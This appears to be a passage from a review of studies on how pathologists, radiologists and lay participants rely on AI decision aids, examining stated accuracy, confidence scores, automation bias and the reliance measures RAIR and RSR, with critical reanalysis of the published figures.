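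An appendix to the 2026 paper splits the estimates by the quality of the advice, so it is the part of the experiment most relevant to correctness on individual cases.

| | Own weight | AI weight | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 | 297 |
| AI further from the truth than the participant's first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 | 234 |

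According to these models, a participant who first estimated 30% and then saw the aid suggest 50% would end up at about 46% if the aid was closer to the truth and about 36% if it was further away. The 95% confidence intervals for the two AI weights, 0.69 to 0.80 and 0.22 to 0.37, do not overlap.

This appears to be strong evidence that pathologists can tell good advice from bad, but Rosbach and colleagues emphasise that participants still moved towards poor advice and so could not disregard it completely.

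Both interpretations call for caution, because part of the pattern would appear even if nobody looked at the aid. Suppose a pathologist ignores it and simply estimates each image again. On one image, the true value is 50%, her first estimate is 30%, and the aid's estimate is 48%. Her second estimate is 45%, so she has moved 15 of the 18 points towards the aid, which looks like a weight of 0.83. On another image, the true value is again 50%, her first estimate is 45%, and the aid's estimate is 20%. Her second estimate is 47%, which looks like a weight of −0.08. She seems to follow good advice and reject bad advice, but she ignored the aid both times and her second estimates were simply closer to the true value.

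Splitting the results by the quality of the aid builds in this effect, because when the aid is closer to the truth than the first estimate, anything that moves the second estimate toward the truth will usually also move it toward the aid. The true difference between the two AI weights is therefore probably smaller than the reported 0.74 versus 0.30. Measuring how much smaller would require a group that repeated the task without the aid.

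Time pressure increased the AI weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues checked this with a second measure, the distance a participant moved from her first estimate divided by the sum of that distance and her remaining distance from the aid's estimate. On this scale of 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. But the measure does not account for direction. A participant who starts at 30%, sees an estimate of 50% from the aid and ends at 20% has moved away from the advice, yet scores 0.25. If hurried estimates are simply less consistent, participants will stray further from their first answers, and the score can rise without any increase in reliance. The AI weight does not have this defect, and it also rose under time pressure.

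### Experience, confidence and shared errors

More experienced participants moved less. Rosbach and colleagues grouped participants into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15, and the score on the second measure fell by 0.06 with each higher band. That adds up to a drop of 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest, compared with an average score of 0.51. Only two of the 28 participants had under five years of experience and 15 had over 15 years, so the experiment provides little information about beginners.

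Experienced pathologists relied less on the aid, but the analysis did not separate good advice from bad, so it does not show whether they relied on it more selectively. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experience may protect pathologists from bad advice but also lead them to neglect good advice.

Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimate later moved slightly less towards the aid, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident in their aided estimate had moved more, by 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the aid leads people to align with it. But participants rated their confidence after submitting each estimate, so moving towards the aid could equally have made them more confident, because the software supported the figure they had just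 adopted.

Agreement between a pathologist and an AI can be dangerous if both are wrong. The companion analysis by Rosbach and colleagues looked at cases where participants were more than five points from the truth both before and after seeing the aid. In 78 of these, the aid erred in the same direction and was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate, and the AI weight was 0.60 and the own weight 0.25. In 139 cases where the aid was more than 15 points from the first estimate, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the aid was close to their own mistake (3.9 compared with 3.2 on the five-point scale).

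The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with one's existing beliefs. The weights are poor evidence for it, because when two numbers are within 15 points of each other, it is hard to determine from a model which of them the final estimate followed. The selection of cases also weakens the evidence, because it left out every participant who started with the shared error and then moved away from it. The higher confidence is easier to interpret, and it shows a harm that RAIR and RSR cannot measure. When the aid repeats a pathologist's mistake, it offers no different answer to switch to, but the pathologist may become less likely to look again or ask a colleague.

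### Carcinomas missed in the larynx

Pathologists can compromise between two estimates of the percentage of tumour cells, but usually not between two diagnoses when one is cancer, and a wrong diagnosis has more direct consequences. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists from different French hospitals read 115 biopsy slides from the larynx and nearby throat. They classified each slide as no dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can precede cancer. Two specialists outside the panel had set the reference labels, meeting to resolve disagreements.

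All eight read every slide twice, once with the AI aid and once without, at least two weeks apart. The order was random, so practice could not systematically favour the aided reading as it could in the tumour-cell experiment. The aid showed its predicted category, a heatmap of the regions behind the prediction, and a confidence score for that slide, which the screen also labelled high or low. The score measures how much more likely the predicted category was, according to the model, than the next most likely one. It varies from slide to slide, unlike a stated accuracy. The researchers do not mention giving the panel an overall accuracy figure.

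The aid helped on average. The panel's sensitivity for invasive carcinoma, the share of carcinomas they recognised, rose from 82.7% to 88.8%. With eight pathologists each reading 39 carcinoma slides, total misses fell from about 54 to 35.

The aid itself missed six of the 39. Splitting the aided readings by whether it was right gives a direct comparison:

| Aided readings of carcinoma slides | AI aid right (33 slides) | AI aid wrong (6 slides) |
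|---|---|---|
| Readings by the eight pathologists | 264 | 48 |
| Carcinoma missed | 16 | 19 |
| Carcinoma found | 248 (94%) | 29 (60%) |

(Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues describe 15 misses on slides that the aid got right, but their total of 35 requires 16.)

The panel found the carcinoma in 60% of readings where the aid pointed to something less serious, so they did not simply copy it. The drop from 94% to 60% is still large, but most of it probably reflects the slides rather than the advice. The slides the aid got wrong included tissue cut at an angle, tissue with crushed cells, and a carcinoma hidden beneath a normal surface, all of which make a slide hard for anyone to read. In 14 of the 19 readings where a pathologist missed a carcinoma along with the aid, the same pathologist had also missed it unaided.

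That leaves five readings, or 1.6% of the 312 aided carcinoma readings, in which a pathologist found the carcinoma without the aid and then missed it with the aid. These are the cases of automation bias. Total misses still fell by 19, so at least 24 readings must have gone from a missed carcinoma to a found one. On this evidence the aid prevented far more missed cancers than it caused, though some readings would have changed in each direction on a second reading even without the aid.

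The AI's false diagnoses of carcinoma seem to have misled none of the pathologists. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the AI mistook three high-grade dysplasias for carcinoma, two of them with high confidence, and that the pathologists corrected all three. However, the specificity they published for the model implies six false carcinoma diagnoses, so the exact count is uncertain.

All six missed carcinomas had a low confidence score. According to Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, the less experienced pathologists disregarded that warning and accepted predictions of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. Specialists made milder mistakes on these slides. One rejected a prediction of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade dysplasia, which was still wrong but would normally lead to closer attention. The researchers propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions. These five readings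 by a handful of people illustrate how a warning can fail, without establishing that inexperience was the reason.

Across all 115 slides, the aid's benefit seemed to depend on its confidence score. Agreement with the reference labels, measured by a linearly weighted kappa, rose from 0.73 to 0.81 with the aid when its confidence was high, but only from 0.52 to 0.53 when its confidence was low. The panel may have relied less on low-confidence predictions, or they may have relied on them just as much and gained almost nothing because those predictions were no better than their own. The kappas don't show which explanation is right.

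### Dividing cells, and majority votes of three

*Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the only pathology study here that reports both RAIR and RSR. Its 32 participants came from ten American medical centres: 12 specialists in nervous-system pathology, six general pathologists, ten residents and four medical students. They looked for mitoses, or dividing cells, in images of meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. The number of mitoses helps determine the tumour's grade, but they are small and rare, and pathologists often overlook them.

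The 48 test images contained 88 mitoses. Three doctors had located them using an antibody stain that colors dividing cells brown, so the reference labels were not based on opinion alone. Participants searched the images unaided in early 2023 and again with an AI aid that summer. The aid drew a box around each suspected mitosis. Participants could turn the aid on and off, adjust its sensitivity, and open a card that explained a particular detection. Gu and colleagues gave participants no details about the AI because teaching them about it would have taken too long.

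Individual participants in Gu and colleagues' study had an average RAIR of 0.779 and an average RSR of 0.735, meaning that they followed the aid in 78% of the cases where it could correct them and in about 27% of those where it could mislead them. They followed it almost three times as often when it was right. Reader A followed the aid in 67% and 75% of these cases, respectively, the pattern of someone who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

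Several features of the study may have inflated these numbers. After the unaided round, participants received a personal report showing where their answers differed from the reference labels. Anyone who learned from it would correct old mistakes with or without the aid, which raises RAIR, although participants lost access to the report after two weeks and waited another three months before the aided round. They also saw a prominent warning to always rely on their own judgement, which would tend to raise RSR. The reliance analysis covers only 25 of the 32 participants. Three of the others had kept the aid switched off for nearly all the images, so the calculation excluded the people who relied on it least.

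Participants opened the explanation card for about 15% of the aid's detections, and 14 of the 29 who used the aid never opened one. The others looked at a card for about four seconds. Eight of the 29 kept the aid's boxes visible for less than a quarter of the time and switched them on briefly for each image. They seem to have used the aid as a final check on their own search.

Most individuals would have done better by relying on the aid more. At the threshold Gu and colleagues had chosen in earlier tests, 96% of the cells the aid marked were real mitoses, and it found 84% of all mitoses. For the average participant working with the aid, both figures were 82%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because about half of them set the aid to its highest sensitivity, which displayed more doubtful detections than the chosen threshold would have.

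Gu and colleagues then tested whether a majority vote would correct individual mistakes. They drew groups of three participants at random and kept only the mitoses that at least two of the three had marked. The participants did not confer, because the researchers combined answers they had already collected. Voting raised RAIR from 0.779 to 0.852, a relative gain of 9%, and RSR from 0.735 to 0.964, a relative gain of 31%.

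Voting helps because different people are misled by different errors. When the aid wrongly marked a cell as dividing, more participants marked it too, but they were seldom a majority in a group of three, so the other members usually outvoted them.

This can't account for the whole increase in RSR. If three people each keep a right answer with a probability of 0.735, independently of one another, a majority of them will keep it with a probability of

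0.735³ + 3 × 0.735² × 0.265 ≈ 0.83.

The published figure is 0.96. A likely reason for the difference is that the groups' RSR, unlike the individuals' RSR, includes only cases in which a majority was right at the start. This excludes the hard cases that one person got right and the other two got wrong. The same formula gives 0.88 for RAIR, close to the published 0.85.

The effect on the diagnosis itself was smaller. The share of marked cells that were real mitoses rose from 82% for individuals to 90% for groups of three, and the share of mitoses found rose from 82% to 84%. Neither gain was statistically significant for groups of three, but the first was for larger groups. Gu and colleagues based their tests on 100 random groups of each size, all drawn from the same small pool of people. These groups overlap heavily, so the tests overstate the strength of the evidence. A vote of three also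 requires three times as many readings, and the researchers suggest reserving larger panels for cases in which the AI's confidence is low or people often make mistakes.

### An earlier result on liver cancer

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when the aid errs, before these studies did. Eleven pathologists tried to tell hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, with and without an AI aid that was right on 84% of the 80 test slides. Models from 2020 are long out of date, but the way the researchers split their results is still useful. They compared aided with unaided readings and did not test one accuracy figure against another.

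On average, the aid made no significant difference to the 11 pathologists' accuracy, but its effect depended heavily on whether the model was right. Using the aid multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.29 on slides where the model was right and by 0.25 on slides where it was wrong. For a pathologist with 85% accuracy unaided, accuracy would rise to about 96% when the model was right and fall to about 59% when it was wrong.

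Slide difficulty largely explains the contrast for the carcinomas of the larynx, but it does not explain this one, because each ratio compares aided with unaided readings of slides in the same group. The aid pulled pathologists towards wrong diagnoses about as strongly as towards right ones. Right outputs raised the odds of the aid's diagnosis by a factor of about 4.3. With wrong outputs, the odds of the right diagnosis fell to 0.253 times their unaided value. Since only two diagnoses were possible, the odds of the aid's wrong diagnosis rose by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.253, or about 4.

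### Recognising a wrong output, or just reading the slide well

In all four studies, pathologists did better or moved further when the aid was right.

| Study | What the figure measures | AI aid right, or closer to the truth | AI aid wrong, or further from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | weight on the AI's percentage | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | carcinomas found with the aid | 94% | 60% |
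| Gu and colleagues | cases in which participants changed to the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 78% | 27% |
| Kiani and colleagues | change in the odds of a right diagnosis | × 4.29 | × 0.25 |

The rows use different measures, so they cannot be ranked. The rows for Rosbach and colleagues and for Gu and colleagues suggest that pathologists' reliance on the AI closely followed whether it was right in each case, while the liver study suggests that it hardly did. Yet the same behaviour could produce all of these results, even if no pathologist recognised that an output was wrong.

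A pathologist can accept a right output and reject a wrong one even if she gives both the same weight. Suppose she always multiplies the odds of the diagnosis the aid suggests by four. On one slide, she favours the wrong diagnosis by 2 to 1, and the aid suggests the right one. The odds become 4 to 2 in favour of the right diagnosis, so she switches. On the next slide, she favours the right diagnosis by 10 to 1, and the aid suggests the wrong one. The odds are now 10 to 4 in favour of her original answer, so she keeps it.

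Her skill at reading slides made the difference. A good pathologist's mistaken impressions tend to be weak and her correct ones strong, so a fixed amount of influence from the aid will overturn more of her mistakes than of her right answers. This would give her a high RAIR, a high RSR, and nearly equal shifts in the odds for right and wrong outputs. Kiani and colleagues' ratios fit this pattern, though two ratios from one set of 80 slides could be similar by coincidence. The same amount of influence would protect her much less on slides where her confident impressions are often wrong.

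Rereading cases also makes pathologists' judgement look better. A pathologist might ignore the aid and be right 80% of the time on each reading, making mistakes at random. On the second reading, she will get right 80% of the cases she first got wrong, which gives her a RAIR of 0.80. She will also get right 80% of the cases she first got right, so her RSR will be 0.80 too. Both values are higher than the averages in the mitosis study, even though she never relied on the aid.

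Real mistakes are less random than that. In Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' study, the panel and the aid both missed a carcinoma in 19 readings, and in 14 of those the pathologist had also missed it in the unaided round. Still, some of the apparent reliance in a two-round study must be ordinary inconsistency between readings. A third round or a separate group without the aid would measure how much. If pathologists in such a group corrected 60% of their earlier mistakes without the aid, an RAIR of 78% would mean that the aid had added only 18 percentage points.

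## Lay participants told different accuracy figures

Several teams have told members of the public different accuracy figures, since they can recruit them online in large numbers. The tasks are very different from pathology, but unlike the Gleason experiment, these studies can isolate the effect of stated accuracy because they assign people to different figures at random.

### Predicting the outcome of speed dates

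Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant judged 40 real speed dates from an earlier study, in which the daters had recorded whether they wanted to see each other again. For each date, participants saw some facts about one dater, the qualities that dater valued in a partner, and the dater's ratings of the other person. They predicted whether the dater wanted a second meeting, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. This judge-first design let the researchers measure both a switch fraction and an agreement fraction.

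One group saw no accuracy figure. Each of the other groups saw one figure, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, in the instructions and again beside every prediction. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 other daters. The models made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so any difference between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

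After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's score, which was 80% for everyone. They then predicted the other 20. They never learned which individual predictions were right.

Before the feedback, the stated accuracy clearly affected how often people followed the model. It accounted for 6.1% of the variation between participants in the switch fraction and 3.6% in the agreement fraction (measured by η²). Participants who saw 90% or 95% followed the model more often than everyone else, while those who saw 60% or 70% behaved much like those who saw no figure. The agreement fraction was about 75% without a figure and about 80% with a figure of 90% or 95% (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023, *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*).

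After the feedback, the figure accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in the switch fraction and 0.7% in the agreement fraction, though both effects were still statistically significant. These percentages make the decline look steeper than it was, because η² depends on the squares of the differences between groups. The differences themselves shrank by a little more than half. The groups that saw 60% and 90% still differed in how often they switched, but those that saw 70% and 90% no longer did. (He and colleagues write that the feedback cancelled out the effect of the figure, which overstates the result.)

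Participants' trust ratings followed the same pattern, with η² falling from 0.049 to 0.008. However, they gave the ratings for both halves at the end, so the feedback could have changed how they remembered feeling before it.

### When the model did much better or worse than its figure

Yin and colleagues then tested whether the stated figure still mattered when the model's observed accuracy was very low or very high. They gave 757 new participants a figure of either 60% or 90%. Halfway through, some participants in each group learned that the model had scored 55%, and others that it had scored 100%. After a perfect score, people who had seen the 90% figure still switched more often than those who had seen 60%. After a score of 55%, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

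A third experiment, with 1,042 participants, used stated figures that were further apart, 50% and 90%. Observed accuracy in the first half was 55%, 80% or 100%, but everyone saw the same predictions in the second half, so the effects of observed accuracy could be compared directly. Participants switched more often after seeing higher accuracy, whichever stated figure they had been given. This time the stated figure still affected reliance at every level of observed accuracy, even 55%. A poor record therefore weakens a stated figure's influence but does not necessarily remove it.

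Participants had good reason to doubt the 90% figure after the model scored 55%. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the figure probably didn't apply to these dates. But a model that is right 60% of the time would get all 20 right even more rarely, and the 60% figure still reduced reliance after a perfect score. Participants may have been quicker to abandon a figure that was too high than one that was too low. Or they may have relied on the model too little after a score of 55% for the stated figure to have an effect.

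In the main experiment, all ten groups (five versions, each with and without a bonus) followed the model more often in the second half, including those who had seen a figure of 95% and then learned that the model had scored only 80%. This is puzzling because these groups should have followed it less if they had compared the score with the stated figure.

Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants (3.4%) had done at least as well as the model in the first half. To test this explanation, the researchers looked at 176 people whose score fell between a stated figure of 60% or 70% and the model's score of 80%. These people would follow the model less after the feedback if they judged it by its stated figure, and more if they judged it by its score. Their switch fractions rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, although the rise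 was not statistically significant in the two smallest groups.

There was one exception. When the model had a stated accuracy of 90% but scored 55%, people who had scored below 55% themselves did not follow it more afterwards. The whole analysis was also exploratory, and no group carried on without feedback, so it is hard to rule out that people simply followed the model more as they grew tired or used to it.

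### Fake hotel reviews and a figure of 50%

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that even telling participants a model was 50% accurate increased their reliance on it. Each participant judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or made up by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Without help, participants were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model was right on 87% of the reviews.

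Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who saw the model's prediction from the start. Those who saw only the prediction judged 61.9% of reviews correctly, compared with 74.6% for those who also saw a sentence giving the model's true accuracy of 87%. These scores suggest that participants agreed with roughly two-thirds of the predictions without the accuracy figure and four-fifths with it.

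Lai and Tan then replaced the true figure with false ones of 70%, 60% and 50%, leaving the predictions unchanged. Participants agreed with the model slightly less often as the stated accuracy fell. Half the reviews were fake, so a model with 50% accuracy would do no better than a coin toss, yet participants who saw that figure still agreed with the model significantly more often than those who saw no figure.

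Following such a model would not have made these participants less accurate, since they were guessing too. That could explain why they did not avoid its advice, but not why they followed it more than advice with no figure. In the same experiment, participants also agreed with the model more often when the researchers highlighted random words in the reviews. Part of the figure's effect may therefore have come from making the prediction look better supported, whatever the number was.

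Also stating the figure as a frequency reduced its effect. Some participants saw the 50% figure with an explanation that the model was right five times out of ten. They agreed with the model about 10% less than participants who saw only the percentage, and no more than those who saw no figure. The explanation makes it harder to overlook that the model is wrong half the time. Lai and Tan tried this wording only with figures of 50% and 60%, so its effect with the much higher figures common for medical software is unknown.

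Yin and colleagues' results differ from these at the low end, where stated accuracies of 60% and 70% made no clear difference in the dating task. One possible reason is that their participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the prediction. Lai and Tan's participants did not, so even a weak reason to follow the model could have been enough to decide their answer.

### The same task after a tutorial

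The effect did not reappear in a follow-up with the same hotel reviews. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) gave participants a short tutorial on how to spot fake reviews, then compared several kinds of help, again with 80 people in each group. One group saw the model's prediction, coloured highlights on the words that most influenced the prediction, and a list of guidelines. Another group saw the same help plus a statement that the model's accuracy was approximately 86%. The statement made no significant difference to how often participants were right or how often they agreed with the model.

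A small sample does not fully explain the result, because the groups were the same size as in the earlier experiment, which detected a large effect. The highlights and guidelines may have reduced the figure's effect. In the 2019 experiment, model-based highlights raised agreement about as much as the 87% figure did.

The tutorial may also have taught participants how accurate the model was. They judged ten example reviews and, after each one, saw the true answer and the model's prediction. The model happened to be right on all ten, so the 86% figure they saw later gave them no new reason to rely on the model.

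Of the comparisons with lay participants, this one is the most similar to the Gleason experiment. In both, the researchers compared giving a single accuracy figure with giving none, all participants had reason to think the advice was good, and the figure made no significant difference.

### Adding the model's confidence in each prediction

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, showed people a model's stated accuracy and a confidence score beside each prediction. The score was the model's own estimate of how likely that prediction was to be right. The 1,224 participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates, with feedback after the first 20, as in the earlier experiment. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the observed accuracy was 55% or 95%. The confidence scores were between 0.5 and 0.8 for half the groups and between 0.8 and 1 for the rest.

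Before the feedback, the effect of stated accuracy was small. Among participants whose model went on to score 55%, those who saw the 90% figure had a switch fraction 5.5 percentage points higher than those who saw 60%. That is a Cohen's d of 0.17, meaning that the gap was 0.17 of a standard deviation. After the feedback, the effects were as follows:

| Effect after feedback (Cohen's d) | Stated accuracy, 90% rather than 60% | Observed accuracy, 95% rather than 55% | High rather than low confidence scores |
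|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction was right | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.15 | 0.35 | no clear effect |
| Switch fraction | 0.19 | 0.75 | no clear effect |
| Self-reported trust | 0.10, uncertain | 0.77 | no clear effect |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on behaviour. It varied by 40 points and stated accuracy by only 30, which slightly favours observed accuracy in the comparison, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between 0.75 and 0.19. Observed accuracy was based on only 20 dates, and Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people may rely too much on such a short record.

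A higher stated accuracy led people to switch more often only if they then saw the model do well. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that the difference in effect between stated accuracies of 60% and 90% faded after people observed an accuracy of 55%.

Participants shown high confidence scores thought the predictions were more likely to be right, but after the feedback they did not follow them more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that anchoring could explain this. Participants rated the chance that a prediction was right on a scale from 0 to 1 just after seeing the model's estimate on the same scale, so their ratings may have moved towards it.

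Case-level confidence scores may still be useful despite these results. Each participant saw either mostly low scores or mostly high ones, so the experiment tested whether people rely more on a model whose confidence is generally high. A pathologist would want the scores to help decide which of the aid's suggestions to question. Rechkemmer and Yin cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people trusted a model more on the cases where its confidence was high.

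The scores must also be informative, and most of them in this experiment were not very informative. All four models tended to be more confident when they were right, but the correlation was clear for only one of them, at 0.64. For the other three it was between 0.18 and 0.28, too weak to be statistically significant over 40 dates.

### Explaining what 75% means

People might ignore an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. He and colleagues tested this by asking participants to decide whether to approve loans, with advice from an AI system whose stated accuracy was 75%. Some participants also saw an analogy that compared the figure with something more familiar. In the main experiment, 281 people were each assigned to one condition. In a second experiment, 248 people saw analogies from several subjects, in case some had failed because a participant knew little about the subject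 or distrusted it.

The analogies did not help people rely on the system when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. Explaining the figure had no significant effect on behaviour, even among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Where an analogy worked well, it slightly improved participants' ratings of their trust but did not change their reliance or performance.

He and colleagues conclude that people under-relied on the system because they overestimated their own skill, not because they misunderstood the figure. This explanation is plausible but untested. A person who believes she is right 85% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, even if she understands the figure well. The explanation also fits Yin and colleagues' experiment, where people relied on the model more after learning their own scores.

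The choice of 75% may also matter, because it is close to the 70% figure that made no clear difference in the dating experiment. The same participants might have responded to a stated accuracy of 95%.

### Probabilities or explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of information about individual predictions. In one experiment, 100 people worked on ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern in each. The AI was right on six. Some participants saw its answer with an explanation written by a language model, and others saw it with the probability the AI gave each option.

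Participants who saw the probabilities found the right answer on 37.5% of the puzzles where the AI was wrong (30 of 80), compared with 16.2% (13 of 80) for those who saw explanations. Each group had 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers from the AI. The differences among the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The two kinds of help also came from different AI models, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

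The order reversed in an experiment with verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors when they saw explanations and 35.0% when they saw probabilities. The explanation group also agreed with more of the AI's right answers, 89.2% compared with 55.0%. Participants could check a written argument against the question's text, but a fluent description of a visual pattern may be harder to check against the pattern itself.

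Neither experiment varied the stated accuracy. In a preliminary study, Cohen and colleagues told all 27 participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Those participants answered 37.0% of the puzzles correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, so they did not always follow its advice even though they knew the figure. The study had no comparison group that wasn't told the figure, so the effect of telling participants is unknown.

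### Do these results conflict with the pathologists' results?

The dating experiments and Lai and Tan's hotel experiment contradict the general claim that people ignore stated accuracy. They conflict less with the Gleason experiment itself, which compared a single figure with none. Experiments with lay participants have produced mixed results for that comparison:

| Experiment | Figure compared with no figure | Result |
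|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, before feedback | 60% or 70% | no clear difference |
| Yin and colleagues, before feedback | 90% or 95% | participants followed the model more |
| Lai and Tan | 50% to 87% | participants followed the model more, even at 50% |
| Lai and colleagues, after a tutorial | 86% | no significant difference |
| He and colleagues | 75% | no improvement in appropriate reliance |

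Even if pathologists respond to stated accuracy as lay people do, the Gleason experiment would probably not have detected the effect. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased the switch fraction by 5.5 percentage points. Only about 13% of the pathologists' judgements were open to correction, so the same increase in switching would have raised their accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. An experiment of that size would have about a 7% chance of detecting this improvement, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

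The effect in Yin and colleagues' main experiment was larger. If their participants varied as much as Rechkemmer and Yin's did, the switch fraction was roughly 17 percentage points higher when participants were told an accuracy of 90% or 95% than when they were told a lower figure or none. An effect of that size would have raised the pathologists' accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points, and the Gleason experiment would have had about a one in four chance of detecting that increase.

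Differences between the experiments could also have contributed, most obviously the range of accuracy figures. The pathologists saw only one figure, which may have matched what they already expected. Yin and colleagues' participants seem to have expected lower accuracy, since those shown no figure acted much like those shown 60% or 70%.

How often people see the accuracy figure may also matter. In the dating experiments, it appeared beside all 40 predictions, so participants were unlikely to miss it. The pathologists saw theirs for only one set of four slides. If they graded that set first, they may have remembered the figure while grading the set that came with AI help but no figure. The lay experiments avoided this problem by giving each figure to a separate group.

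The two groups also differed in skill. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants were right on only 53.6% of the first 20 dates when they judged alone. They had little basis for questioning the model's prediction, so its accuracy was one of the best clues available. The pathologists graded 87% of slides correctly without help and could check a suggestion against the glands on the slide.

But skill could also make the stated accuracy matter more. Someone who is right 54% of the time should usually follow any model with an accuracy between 60% and 95%, so the exact figure makes little difference to what they should do. A pathologist who is right 87% of the time should rely much more on an aid that is right 95% of the time than on one that is right 75% of the time. The lay participants responded to the figure but did not use it especially well, since most would have scored higher by following the model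 every time.

Stakes are a weaker explanation, because neither the pathologists nor the lay participants were making decisions about real patients. In the main dating experiment, half the participants earned an extra 10 cents for each right answer, up to $4 on top of a flat payment of $1.50. The bonus had no significant effect on how often they followed the model. Yin and colleagues caution that results from such small payments are weak evidence about how doctors make life-or-death decisions.

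## Doctors who saw evidence of the AI's accuracy

Studies so far give little sign that doctors change how much they rely on an AI aid after seeing evidence of its accuracy, although gaps in each study make this uncertain. In contrast, lay participants who learned a model's score halfway through a task then followed the model more if the score was high. Doctors have at least as much reason to respond to such evidence, since an aid's record on cases they read themselves is more relevant to their work than a figure in a leaflet.

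### Prostate scans, read with and without a performance report

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy to look for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. Even experienced radiologists often disagree about these scans. The researchers trained an AI model to predict whether a scan showed cancer and to outline any suspicious area. Biopsy results served as the correct answer for every test case.

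In the first round, each radiologist read 75 cases. For each one they gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final diagnosis. At least 30 days later they read 100 cases, 50 of them repeated from the first round. This time the AI's prediction was on the screen from the start, and they gave only one diagnosis.

Before the second round, each radiologist saw a report on the first. It gave the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of the radiologist alone, the radiologist with the AI, and the AI alone. Specificity is the share of patients without significant cancer who were correctly cleared. The report also showed how often the radiologist had disagreed with the AI, how often they had changed their mind, and how many of those changes were right. The radiologists had to answer a question about these figures before continuing. The report gave only totals, so they didn't learn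 which cases they or the AI had got wrong.

| Cases | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all 75 | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second round, all 100 | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| The 50 repeated cases, first round | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| The 50 repeated cases, second round | not measured | 64.7% | 70.0% |

The AI made the radiologists significantly more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. Their accuracy with the AI rose from 66.2% to 69.6% after the report because the new cases were easier. The AI was right on 82% of the new cases, compared with 70% of the repeated ones. On the repeated cases, the radiologists gave about four fewer right answers out of 400 after the report. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference on any measure.

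Each round had 400 judgements, so the margin of error on that comparison is about 6.6 percentage points if the judgements are independent. The margin should be narrower because the same people judged the same cases, but the small number of radiologists limits how far the result applies to others. The data are therefore consistent with an improvement of a few points, which would have been enough to bring the radiologists level with the AI.

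### What the radiologists did when the AI disagreed

In the first round, the radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings. They changed to its answer in 37 of these, a switch fraction of 20%. The published counts show who was right each time:

| Initial disagreements | Changed to the AI's answer | Kept their own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, radiologist wrong | 29 | 80 | 109 |
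| AI wrong, radiologist right | 8 | 64 | 72 |

RAIR was therefore 29 ÷ 109, or 27%, and RSR was 64 ÷ 72, or 89%. The AI rarely misled the radiologists, but they rejected most of its corrections. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* behaved similarly, with an RAIR of 10% and an RSR of 86%.

The AI was right in 60% of the disagreements. If the radiologists had always followed it, they would have given 37 more right answers than they did alone. They switched to its answer in only a fifth of the disagreements but still gained 18 right answers, about half as many. Switching gained them 29 and lost them eight, and one radiologist lost three more by changing right answers that matched the AI's. They gained this much because they chose fairly well when to switch. Of their switches, 78% led to the right answer,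 compared with the 60% they could expect from switching at random. But when they kept their own answer in a disagreement, they were right only 44% of the time, so they relied on the AI too little.

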